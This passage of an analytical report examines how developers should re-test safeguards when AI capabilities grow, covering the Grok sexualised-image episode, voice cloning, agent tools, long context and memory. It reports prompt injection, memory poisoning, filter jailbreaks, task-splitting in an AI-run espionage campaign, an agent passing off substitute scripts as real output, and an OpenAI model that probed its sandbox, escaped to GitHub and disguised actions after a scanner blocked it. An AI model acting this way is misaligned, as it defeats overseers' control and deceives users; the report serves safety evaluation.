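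The result also dates from January 2026, before Images 2.0 came out. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (August 2026) tested existing detectors on pictures from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, including receipts, documents and screenshots. The detectors did worse on these than on the older kinds of image they were built for. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) introduced a dataset of AI-generated documents because detection research had concentrated on natural photographs. An insurer that bought detection software in 2025 may have weaker protection than it believes, even if its software and procedures haven't changed.

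### Grok and the editing of real people's photos

The worst harm from image editing so far came from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI and built into his social network X. Newswav reports that on 29 December 2025, X offered its users a feature for altering photos of real people. Many used it to remove someone's clothes or put the person in a bikini or a sexual pose, and the results often appeared publicly on X.

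The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok's image feature produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. It based this on an AI-assisted analysis of a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images produced in that period, which found that 12,995, or 65%, were sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). The group also estimated that there were about 23,000 sexualised images of children. The New York Times (2026) used a more conservative method, covered nine days and counted only images of women. It estimated 1.8 million sexualised images, or 41% of posts.

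The two figures are compatible, given how differently the teams counted. With a sample of 20,000, chance alone could move the 65% by less than one percentage point. The figure for children rests on only about a hundred images in the sample, so chance could move it by around 20% either way. A larger uncertainty is how accurately the software identified sexualised images and people who looked like children. The totals may also include some pictures of consenting adults. The scale is still large, since even the lower estimate comes to about 140 images a minute.

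X first responded by warning that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 9 January 2026 X limited the feature to paying subscribers. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X announced on 14 January that the Grok account could no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that X would block users from making such images in countries where they are illegal.

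The restrictions had gaps and did nothing about images already in circulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the changes reportedly covered the public Grok account on X but not the separate Grok Assistant. On the morning of 15 January, users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear. On the same day, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and some that X had taken down still opened from their direct web addresses.

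Regulators responded faster than usual. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. When X announced its new limits, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but continued the investigation. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and Britain's data protection regulator followed. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) called xAI's retreat a rare win for regulators. Final decisions have taken much longer, and the Commission's case was still open on 3 December 2026, eleven months after the feature appeared. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools had just taken effect by then.

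### A new skill or a loose policy?

By December 2025, websites and apps had offered to remove clothes from photos for years, and general image models could already edit photos of real people. OpenAI launched a generator that could edit such photos in March 2025, with a rule against editing photos of children, a classifier to enforce that rule, and extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic photos of children, and OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. A company launching a similar feature nine months later could have followed this example.

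The evidence therefore points mainly to policy. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Plaintiffs suing xAI also allege that Grok lacked industry-standard guardrails. The system complied with simple typed requests.

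Better editing probably contributed. These images hurt people because the face remains recognisable, and older tools often distorted it. But the larger change was in the number of attempts. Someone who wanted one of these images in 2024 had to find a disreputable website and upload a photo. On X, the photo, the tool and the audience were in the same place. The third screening question, about cost and how many people could do the harm, would have flagged the feature even if the underlying model had not improved.

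A safeguard evaluation would have revealed the problem in an afternoon. Testers could have uploaded photos of adult volunteers, or of people who do not exist, and asked the system in plain language to remove the clothes. Tests involving children need more care, because in many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of them, even for a safety test. But testers can check whether the system recognises and refuses ordinary photos of children, as OpenAI did with its classifier, without asking for anything illegal. They would then have to repeat the tests after every fix on every surface, including the Grok Assistant.

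EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, and X had published three annual reports. Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". That rating may have been defensible when X only hosted pictures that people uploaded, but it was no longer defensible once X could generate them. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes.

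Google had a milder version of the same problem when it added Nano Banana to Google Earth. According to press reports cited in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a paper on synthetic visual evidence, Google removed it after a day amid concerns about misinformation. People could already use Nano Banana elsewhere, but an altered satellite image is more believable when it comes from a program people trust for real satellite images.

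### Whether safeguards kept up in 2026

Since Grok, several companies have continued to improve their image models, and it is not obvious that safeguards have improved as quickly. In October 2026, Kern (2026), in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, reported that researchers had got round the filters meant to stop OpenAI's and Google's models from making nude images, and that newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones. Researchers can also automate the search for such gaps. *RISE* (2026) presents an automated system for red-teaming image generators.

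If newer models are more vulnerable, the cause could be a gain in skill or a change in policy. A model that understands indirect requests better may also understand requests that a filter does not recognise, so better instruction-following would weaken the safeguard. Or the companies may have loosened their filters to annoy fewer customers. The two explanations call for different remedies. Testing the new model with the old filters, and the old model with the new filters, would help show which is right, but only the developers can easily do that.

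The results of OpenAI's own re-test of Images 2.5 look reassuring by comparison, but the test used a fixed set of prompts, which OpenAI lists as a limitation. In the sexual category, unsafe images got through 0.52% and 1.04% of the time for the two new models, against 2.07% for Images 2.0, though the differences were not statistically significant. A fixed set works well for comparing versions because each is tested on the same prompts, but it does not measure how often an attacker would succeed by adapting after each refusal. A re-test needs both fixed prompts and adaptive attacks, and the attacks have to be new each time because developers can train their filters on earlier ones.

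Election images show the other way a re-test can come out too well, which is when a company tests against its own policy and so can't detect that the policy is too loose. In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated a set of disinformation tests they had given six image generators in the spring, and found that only one company showed real improvement in safety. Their analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, is titled *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, and willingness depends more on policy and safeguards than on skill. OpenAI's test, by contrast, found political images breaking its rules in well under 1% of cases for both Images 2.5 models. The two tests used different prompts and may also count different things, because a fake election image that a company's policy permits is not a violation in the company's own test. Outside testers who write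 their own definition of harm can detect a policy that permits too much.

### Cloning a voice from a short sample

To copy a voice, a model has to separate what someone says from how that person sounds. Older systems needed hours of recordings of one speaker. Newer ones learn from thousands of speakers how voices differ in pitch, rhythm and accent, so they need only a short sample to imitate a new speaker reading any text. Microsoft's VALL-E, a research model from January 2023, trained on 60,000 hours of English speech and could imitate a new speaker from a three-second recording. Most people have posted at least that much of their speech online or will say that much to anyone who phones them.

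Voice cloning helps a criminal most when the victim knows the voice. Comedians can imitate a president, but they don't practise the voices of private people, such as an accountant's boss or a grandmother's grandson. Before cloning, a caller pretending to be a relative had to rely on a bad line and a frightened listener. The amount of recorded speech that cloning required therefore limited fraud against private people, just as garbled lettering limited forged receipts, and ordinary technical progress removed both limits.

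In the best-known case, thousands of voters received a phone call on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The political consultant Steve Kramer had commissioned the call. Paul Carpenter, the magician who made the recording, told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. He had used a service from the voice AI company ElevenLabs, which suspended the account.

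Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls (Tuquero, 2024). It later fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Both penalties concerned false caller identification rather than the cloned voice itself. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate in June 2025. Tuquero's article for the fact-checkers at PolitiFact, *'Not the AI election'*, concluded that AI had not defined the 2024 campaign.

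The robocall is weaker evidence for the danger of voice cloning than its fame suggests. Kramer needed one short recording of a voice many people can imitate, and an impressionist could have supplied it. The calls spread because of cheap dialling and a false caller ID, both of which already existed. Cloning made the job faster and cheaper. The cloning service's loose policy mattered at least as much, because the service could have refused the sample if it had compared new samples with the voices of well-known politicians.

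### Preset voices and consent checks

OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can listen and speak directly without first turning speech into text, had the same skill. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI restricted the model to a few preset voices created with voice actors. A separate classifier checked the output and stopped the conversation if the voice no longer matched the chosen preset.

The classifier turned out to be necessary because, in rare cases during testing, the model began to speak in a voice like the user's, though nobody had asked for this or built it as a feature. In a recording that OpenAI published, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in an imitation of the red-teamer it has been talking to. It had learned to continue conversations as audio, and that audio included the user's voice. A test of the advertised features would not have covered this behavior.

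OpenAI reported that the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voices in its internal tests, and that about 4% of its alarms in English were false. OpenAI knew that GPT-4o could clone voices, so the safety argument for the model's voice depended on this one classifier. Any update to the model's speech would therefore be a reason to re-test the classifier. OpenAI also restricted Voice Engine, a tool that could clone a voice from a 15-second sample. When it announced the tool in March 2024, it gave access only to a small group of partners, citing the risk of misuse.

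Other companies sold cloning to the public. ElevenLabs released a test version in January 2023, and within days people used it to fake recordings of celebrities saying hateful things. The company responded by limiting cloning to paying subscribers. X tried the same remedy with Grok three years later. Requiring payment makes users easier to trace and may discourage pranksters, but the Biden recording shows that a determined customer will pay.

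Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, examined the consent checks of six voice-cloning products in March 2025. Four of them, from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. Users generally only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Descript and Resemble AI made cloning without consent harder. Descript, for instance, asked for a recording of the speaker reading a statement of consent. This is a better check because a fraudster who has only an existing clip of someone's voice is unlikely to have a recording of them reading that statement. But a good enough clone from another service could read it, so the effectiveness of each company's check depends partly on its competitors' checks.

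Listeners can no longer be relied on to notice that a voice is cloned. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played people real voices and AI copies of them. Listeners took a copy to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time. They correctly recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They would probably do no better over a phone line, which removes much of the detail from a voice.

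Criminals have used voice cloning. The FBI warned in May 2025 that impostors had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the name of senior US officials since April. In July, the press reported on a State Department cable that described someone using AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacting three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. It is harder to estimate how much cloning has added to ordinary phone fraud, because victims rarely have a recording, and a shaken parent who says "it sounded exactly like my son" might have said the same about a human actor.

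The evidence supports the view that voice fraud against private people stems from a gain in model skill, since nobody could previously imitate an arbitrary stranger on demand. Who could use that skill then depended on weak consent checks. Before release, a developer adding speech to an existing model therefore needs to test whether people who know a speaker accept the copy over the phone, with the model's restrictions switched off. The developer also needs to test whether someone with a stranger's public recording, a false name and a few dollars can get the product to speak in that stranger's voice. Consumer Reports ran this second test with no special access, so the companies could have run it before launch.

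## Code execution, longer context and memory

A forged receipt or a cloned voice does no harm until somebody sends it to a victim. Tools let a model do some of the work that would otherwise need a person. A chat model without tools can write a program, but the user has to run it, paste back any error message and ask for a correction. This takes time and enough skill to tell whether the program works. A model with code execution can run the program, check the result and fix errors without the user.

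The feedback from running code matters more than the convenience. Suppose a model gets a step right 30% of the time, and running the program shows whether it worked. Five independent attempts raise the chance of success to 83%. A pathway of five such steps would succeed about 0.2% of the time with one attempt per step and 40% of the time with five, with no change to the model's weights. Nobody has to pick out the successful attempt, as a forger has to pick out the best invoice, because running the program identifies it. The real gain is smaller because models tend to repeat their mistakes. It also depends on how quickly and clearly a step fails. A broken program fails in seconds, while a laboratory culture can take days to fail and gives little indication of why.

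When a developer adds a tool, the first and third screening questions, about bottlenecks and cost, apply to every pathway in which the user previously had to carry out the actions themselves.

### ChatGPT agent and the biology threshold

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it was a new model in the same family as o3, OpenAI's existing reasoning model. It combined a research mode that read many web pages, a browser the model could operate, a terminal for running code, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. OpenAI already offered the research mode and the browser as separate products.

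Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, its first product in that class. The company defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. It applied the classification as a precaution because its previous models were already close to the threshold and the agent was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that recent improvements might each look minor but could together push a model past the threshold. Comparing the agent with only the previous release would have missed their combined effect.

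The tools probably helped the agent on questions that required searching the literature. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that depended on a thorough search, and it answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. A model no better than o3 would get four or more at most about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, though ten hand-picked questions are weak evidence. On 15 hard questions from a virology test, the agent failed just as o3 did. SecureBio concluded that the agent was roughly at o3's level except on tasks that benefit from finding and analysing several sources, where it was better in ways that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

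Seven outside experts who tried a version without refusals thought it might reduce days of research to minutes. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. When SecureBio asked the agent to use a protein-design program, the agent failed to install it, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's.

In cybersecurity, the agent did about as well as o3. Its terminal was new to ChatGPT's users, but OpenAI's cyber tests had already given o3 a computer with hacking tools. A developer that looked only at the unchanged score could have missed a real change in what its customers could do. Testing a model with more tools than the current product offers is good practice, provided that the developer treats the higher score as the one that counts.

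The case doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because OpenAI also trained a new model. Running a model on the same test with and without browsing gives better evidence. OpenAI did this on a set of questions about unwritten laboratory know-how and saw some improvement from browsing.

The product SecureBio was testing also changed during the test. Partway through, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. A team that had started testing that week might have reported that the tools added nothing.

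The High classification required OpenAI to add safeguards, including an automated monitor that checked every user message, tool call and final answer. But some of the agent's own defences were weaker than those of an earlier browsing product built on o3. In one test, web pages contained hidden instructions to fetch and leak private data. The agent resisted them 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the earlier product. It refused risky financial tasks 89% of the time, compared with 98%. These tests left out the filters around the model, but they still show that adding tools can call for a new safeguard evaluation even when the model's dangerous knowledge has barely changed.

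OpenAI's decision looks right, but it rested on judgement. Another company with the same scores could have called each change small and kept its model's rating below High without breaking a rule of this kind.

### The Claude Code espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

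Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign by Anthropic's estimate. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure the next day.

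The attackers relied mostly on open-source security tools. They built their own scaffold to connect those tools to Claude, record the state of each attack and carry work over between sessions for days at a time. They also deceived the model about the purpose of the work and split it into small tasks that each looked legitimate alone. The second screening question is whether harm can take a form that the filters do not check. A sequence of ordinary requests can do so if the filters check each request separately.

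Security specialists disagreed about how much the report proved. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part. CyberScoop counted at least four points at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work. Klein estimated that the operation would have needed about ten people without Claude. That fits the figure of 80 to 90%, though both estimates come from Anthropic. Someone who does only a tenth to a fifth of the work can cover what five to ten people did before.

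Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other victims recognise the same attacker. He also said existing defences could already detect the techniques. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had really accelerated. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted the low success rate and suggested that Claude's unreliability might explain it. Anthropic had itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes produced credentials that didn't work.

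Easterly's objection seems the most important. The 80 to 90% figure measures the model's share of the work, which doesn't show how much difference the model made. A program that sends a million spam emails also does nearly all of the work. Running the attackers' framework with a Claude model from a year earlier would be more informative, and Anthropic was probably the only organisation that could have run that test. Even the sceptics' account is enough to justify re-testing, though, because if a few skilled people can run an operation that used to need ten, the answer to the third screening question is yes.

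Later evidence also makes the human-built framework less reassuring. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The espionage group used 30 known attack techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk actors in the data. A scaffold that let the model chain the stages of an attack together was the more lasting sign of a dangerous actor. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September this way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that publicly available frameworks reproduced much of the scaffold.

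Anthropic chose its most notable cases for that report, so they don't indicate how common such attacks are. But if a developer had written in its risk-assumption register in 2025 that only a skilled team could build the framework, someone else's free software would have made that row false without any change to Claude.

### More room for work, and for safeguards to fail

Context windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to as many as 2 million in Grok 4 Fast. A long novel is roughly 200,000 tokens. When the window is short, the user has to choose which file of a program or which letter from a legal case to show the model, and choosing well takes expertise. A long enough window removes that step, because the user can provide the entire codebase or case file and ask what matters. The model could then look for software flaws that exist only in the way two distant files interact, or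 search 10,000 stolen emails for a thief who may not know which ones are worth money.

A longer window also allows conversations longer than any used to test the safeguards. Researchers had shown by 2024 that long inputs can weaken a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledges that, in ordinary use too, the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but give an answer that breaches the safeguards after many messages over a long period.

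OpenAI wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises had prompted the post. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* connected it to a lawsuit by Maria and Matt Raine, a Californian couple who say ChatGPT assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI's general admission does not establish what happened in that case. OpenAI also did not publish how long conversations ran before its safeguards weakened or how often the safeguards failed, so other developers could not use the post to decide how long their own tests should be.

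A week later, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and to introduce parental controls within a month. The Decoder later reported that, according to OpenAI, an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. These tests were probably harder than the earlier ones, in which the model responded safely 95% of the time, because a rate that high cannot rise by 50%. OpenAI built the May tests around difficult cases in which the risk became clear only gradually. A developer that had relied on the earlier 95% would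 have had little reason to look for the failures that the later changes reduced.

### What the measurements show

The effect of length is hard to measure because a long input can also make a model worse at its task. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that a model carries out with simulated tools, alongside harmless versions of the same tasks. They added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, such as random tokens, fiction or Wikipedia articles, and recorded how often each model refused and how much of the task it completed. The results below are for random padding placed after the task.

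| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to somewhere between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

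Grok's final refusal rate is given as a range because the paper's abstract puts it at about 10%, while the results section describes it as half the starting rate, which would be 40%. Refusals fell in either case, but Grok could no longer complete even the harmless tasks at that length, so an attacker would have gained little from its weaker refusals.

Better use of a long context can therefore be a dangerous gain. Suppose an update lets a model like Grok work well at 200,000 tokens but leaves its refusals at that length as weak as before. The model could then complete the harmful tasks, even though the developer added no harmful knowledge and weakened no safeguard. The advertised context window might not change, since Grok's was already 2 million tokens when its performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000. A register entry should record the longest context at which the model still works,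 because that length can increase without any announcement.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects for requests that state a harmful aim openly. They put 100 such requests to 15 models. On average, the models responded safely 100% of the time with no added context, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. One model's rate at 64,000 tokens was only 55%, so a developer can't assume that its own model is near the average.

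Longer conversations can also produce more failures even if the safeguards do not weaken, because an attacker gets more chances. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and then ten, a turn being one message from an automated attacker and the model's reply. In scenarios designed to expose instability over long tasks, the share of unsafe runs rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. In the other categories together, it rose from 30.9% to 35.5%. If every turn had carried the same risk, the share in those other categories would have reached about 60% by the tenth turn. The extra turns exposed more unsafe behaviour, but these totals are not evidence that the risk rose from turn to turn. The vulnerable scenarios may have failed early and left the sturdier ones.

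Scoring each turn separately shows more clearly how safe behaviour weakens during a conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) did this for simulated conversations between chatbots and vulnerable users, and scores for concerning behaviour rose as the conversations went on. Individual conversations varied, however. Some showed almost no escalation, some got worse gradually, some went wrong just after the first turn and stayed that way, and some recovered. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) likewise found that safe behaviour on the first turn does not reliably predict later behaviour. It notes that existing multi-turn tests commonly stop after three to ten turns.

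Safeguards don't always weaken as conversations get longer. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a safety system built for mental health conversations and found no significant drop in performance between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. It included too few longer conversations to show what happens beyond that. *Drift No More?* (2025) argues that a model's departure from its instructions can level off, and that developers can change the level at which it settles. If that is right, a developer could test increasingly long conversations until the results stop changing. But a plateau measured on harmless rewriting tasks might not hold when someone is trying to make the model depart from its instructions.

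Agents can also stop following a rule when no attacker is present. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) studied cases in which a user sets a safety constraint, the work moves on to something else, and the agent later resumes the original task as if the constraint no longer applied. All seven models showed this failure in a test of 412 matched cases, and the rate reached 11.5% on GPT-5.5. Failing about one time in nine would be a serious defect in an agent asked to tidy a mailbox without deleting anything.

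Newer models appear better at keeping to a goal. In an earlier study of goal drift, *Technical Report* (2025), all the agents tended to drift more on long tasks where their surroundings pushed them towards another goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated that study's stock-trading simulation with more recent models. Each model had to maximise profit over 30 steps while receiving messages that urged it to favour environmental goals. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

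The researchers then had the newer models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and others identified the right goal but failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across both versions of the test. Developers often replace a model while users are in the middle of long tasks, or route part of a task to a cheaper one. A new model that passes every test from a clean start may still pick up bad behaviour from the context its predecessor left. Testers can check for this by starting some runs from the old model's unfinished work, including work that has gone wrong.

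### Memory carries effects into later sessions

A context window normally empties when a conversation ends. With persistent memory, the product saves notes about the user, the task or the rules to follow, and adds the relevant ones to later conversations. The weights stay the same, but the model no longer starts from the state that the developer tested. Two users of the same version can get different behaviour because their stored notes differ, and the behaviour one user sees can change over six months without any update.

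Most safety tests begin with an empty memory and end with the session. They therefore assume, usually without saying so, that nothing in one conversation can affect the next. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests what happens when that assumption is false. An agent first encounters malicious instructions in a message, document or web page, and the testers check whether it has saved them. They then remove the original material, keep the memory, and start a new session with a legitimate task. Agents often completed the new task with no detectable sign of trouble while making critical decisions in the attacker's favour. A test that inspected only the second session would show a harmless request and a completed task.

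Memory can cause problems without an attacker. *PersistBench* (2026) gave 18 models stored memories about a user and tested for two faults. The median failure rate was 53% for cross-domain leakage, in which information from one part of the user's life influences an answer about another, and over 90% for sycophancy, in which the model tells users what it expects them to want to hear. The test cases were built to expose these faults, so the figures do not measure how often ordinary users encounter them. Models that made good use of helpful memories were not reliably better at ignoring harmful ones, so a developer's announcement of better memory is not evidence that the model handles memories safely.

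Memory can also strengthen safeguards. OpenAI's May 2026 changes included "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious safety concern arises. A question that looks harmless in a new chat may be concerning given what the user wrote the week before. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The notes also need testing, because a false one could make the model treat an ordinary user as dangerous. They scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether the graders were human or automated.

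*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating memory as a separate safety boundary, with controls over what the system writes, keeps, retrieves and deletes. It makes sense to re-test all four when any part of a memory feature changes. The simplest control is to leave memory out. OpenAI disabled it in ChatGPT agent at launch because hidden instructions on a web page might have tricked the agent into leaking what it remembered, and wrote that it might revisit the decision. A developer that later switches memory on removes a safeguard its original assessment relied on, even if customers notice only that the product is more convenient.

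### Tools, context and memory together

Each of these capabilities makes up for a limitation of the others. An agent with tools but little context loses track of a long job. A model with a large context but no tools can produce a good plan, but the user has to carry it out. Memory lets a model continue work from earlier sessions, but is of limited use if the model can't act on what it has stored. Together they allow an agent to work unattended for hours or days, and each safeguard then has to keep working for much longer.

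OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal general-purpose model that was trained to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it from reaching the outside world, found one, and published its result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method.

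Earlier models had faced the same kind of barrier and stopped trying. The sandbox had looked secure partly because no model had tried to get past it for long enough. The register's assumption that "the sandbox contains the model" depended on the model's persistence as much as on the software, and it became false when persistence improved. A ten-minute test of tool use would have missed the problem. Per-step reliability is part of the explanation, because a model has to make few mistakes to stay on course for an hour, but so is the tendency to keep trying.

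In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was meant to solve itself. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing and tried again. OpenAI observed that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The espionage group had deliberately exploited the same weakness by giving Claude small tasks that concealed the larger one. Here the model arrived at a similar result with no attacker involved, so a fix that covers only malicious users would miss cases like this.

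OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. A new monitor reviews whole sessions instead of single actions and can pause a session to alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

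That is a good example of re-evaluation, but OpenAI had built its new safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed, so they were likely to do better on those than on a new kind of failure. The pause worked because only a limited group inside the company had access. A developer that gives the same combination of skills to millions of customers at once would be pausing a product many of them depend on.

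Researchers have begun to build tests that follow an agent through a whole task. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 2,500 runs. The attacker adapted to the agent's replies, and the agent's actions had lasting effects. The test sorts each run into one of five outcomes, including unsafe completion and needless refusal, and also checks whether an agent that refuses at first complies later. The runs averaged 14.7 turns, which is long for a safety test but short compared with the work of an agent that runs for hours. For such an agent, a good result would still leave much of the product's normal use untested.

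Testing tools, context and memory one at a time covers only three of the eight configurations that are possible when each can be switched on or off. It misses the four that combine features, including the one customers will use. For a capability evaluation, it makes sense to begin with everything switched on, since a model that fails a harmful task with all three features will probably fail with fewer. Testing safeguards only in that configuration is unsafe, because safety summaries are a form of memory and a user who can switch memory off might also remove a protection. The developer therefore needs to test safeguards with memory off as well.

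## Noticing that a deployed model has gained a skill

The four screening questions help only after somebody has noticed a gain. A gain is easy to notice when a company announces a new image generator. It is harder to notice when a skill arises as a side effect, as when GPT-4o began to imitate its users' voices in testing, or when outsiders draw more capability from a model than its developer did. A developer has three main sources of evidence about such gains: a log of what it changed, small skill tests repeated on every version, and how people use the product.

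### Change logs, small tests and reports from users

A change log records every alteration to the product, including new weights and changes to the system prompt, tools, filters, routing, memory, context length and the computation the model may use for an answer. A log takes little effort to keep, and the developer can read it before users get the change. If the log shows that speech input was switched on, whoever keeps the risk-assumption register can check the row about a misuse filter that processes only text.

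A log entry such as "further training on customer-service conversations" is less useful because it records only what the developer meant to do, and won't show whether the training also made the model better at manipulating people. Logs can also be incomplete. An engineer who doubles a tool's time limit because customers keep complaining may not think of that as a safety matter, and so may not record it. Having the deployment software write the entries automatically is safer, because nobody has to decide whether a change is important before recording it.

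Small skill tests can catch side effects of changes to the model. The developer chooses a few dozen short tasks for each assumption in its register and runs the same tasks on every version. It turns the filters off and, if possible, tests a copy of the model that doesn't refuse, so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability. A jump in the score on laboratory troubleshooting questions, for example, is a good reason to run a full trial with novices.

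On long tasks in these tests, the developer can detect a gain earlier by scoring each step, because all-or-nothing scores hardly change at first while the individual steps improve.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of showing a gain by luck, 64% of versions will trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Requiring a test to show the gain twice, the second time on fresh tasks, lowers that to about 5%, although evaluators will then miss some small but real gains.

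Even a well-designed test set covers only the skills somebody thought to include. Users try other things, as they did in 2025 with fake receipts. They tend to give up on tasks a model does badly and come back when they hear it has improved. So a developer can watch for new kinds of request, longer jobs, and tasks that users used to abandon and now finish. Abuse reports and outside researchers' findings can also reveal new skills.

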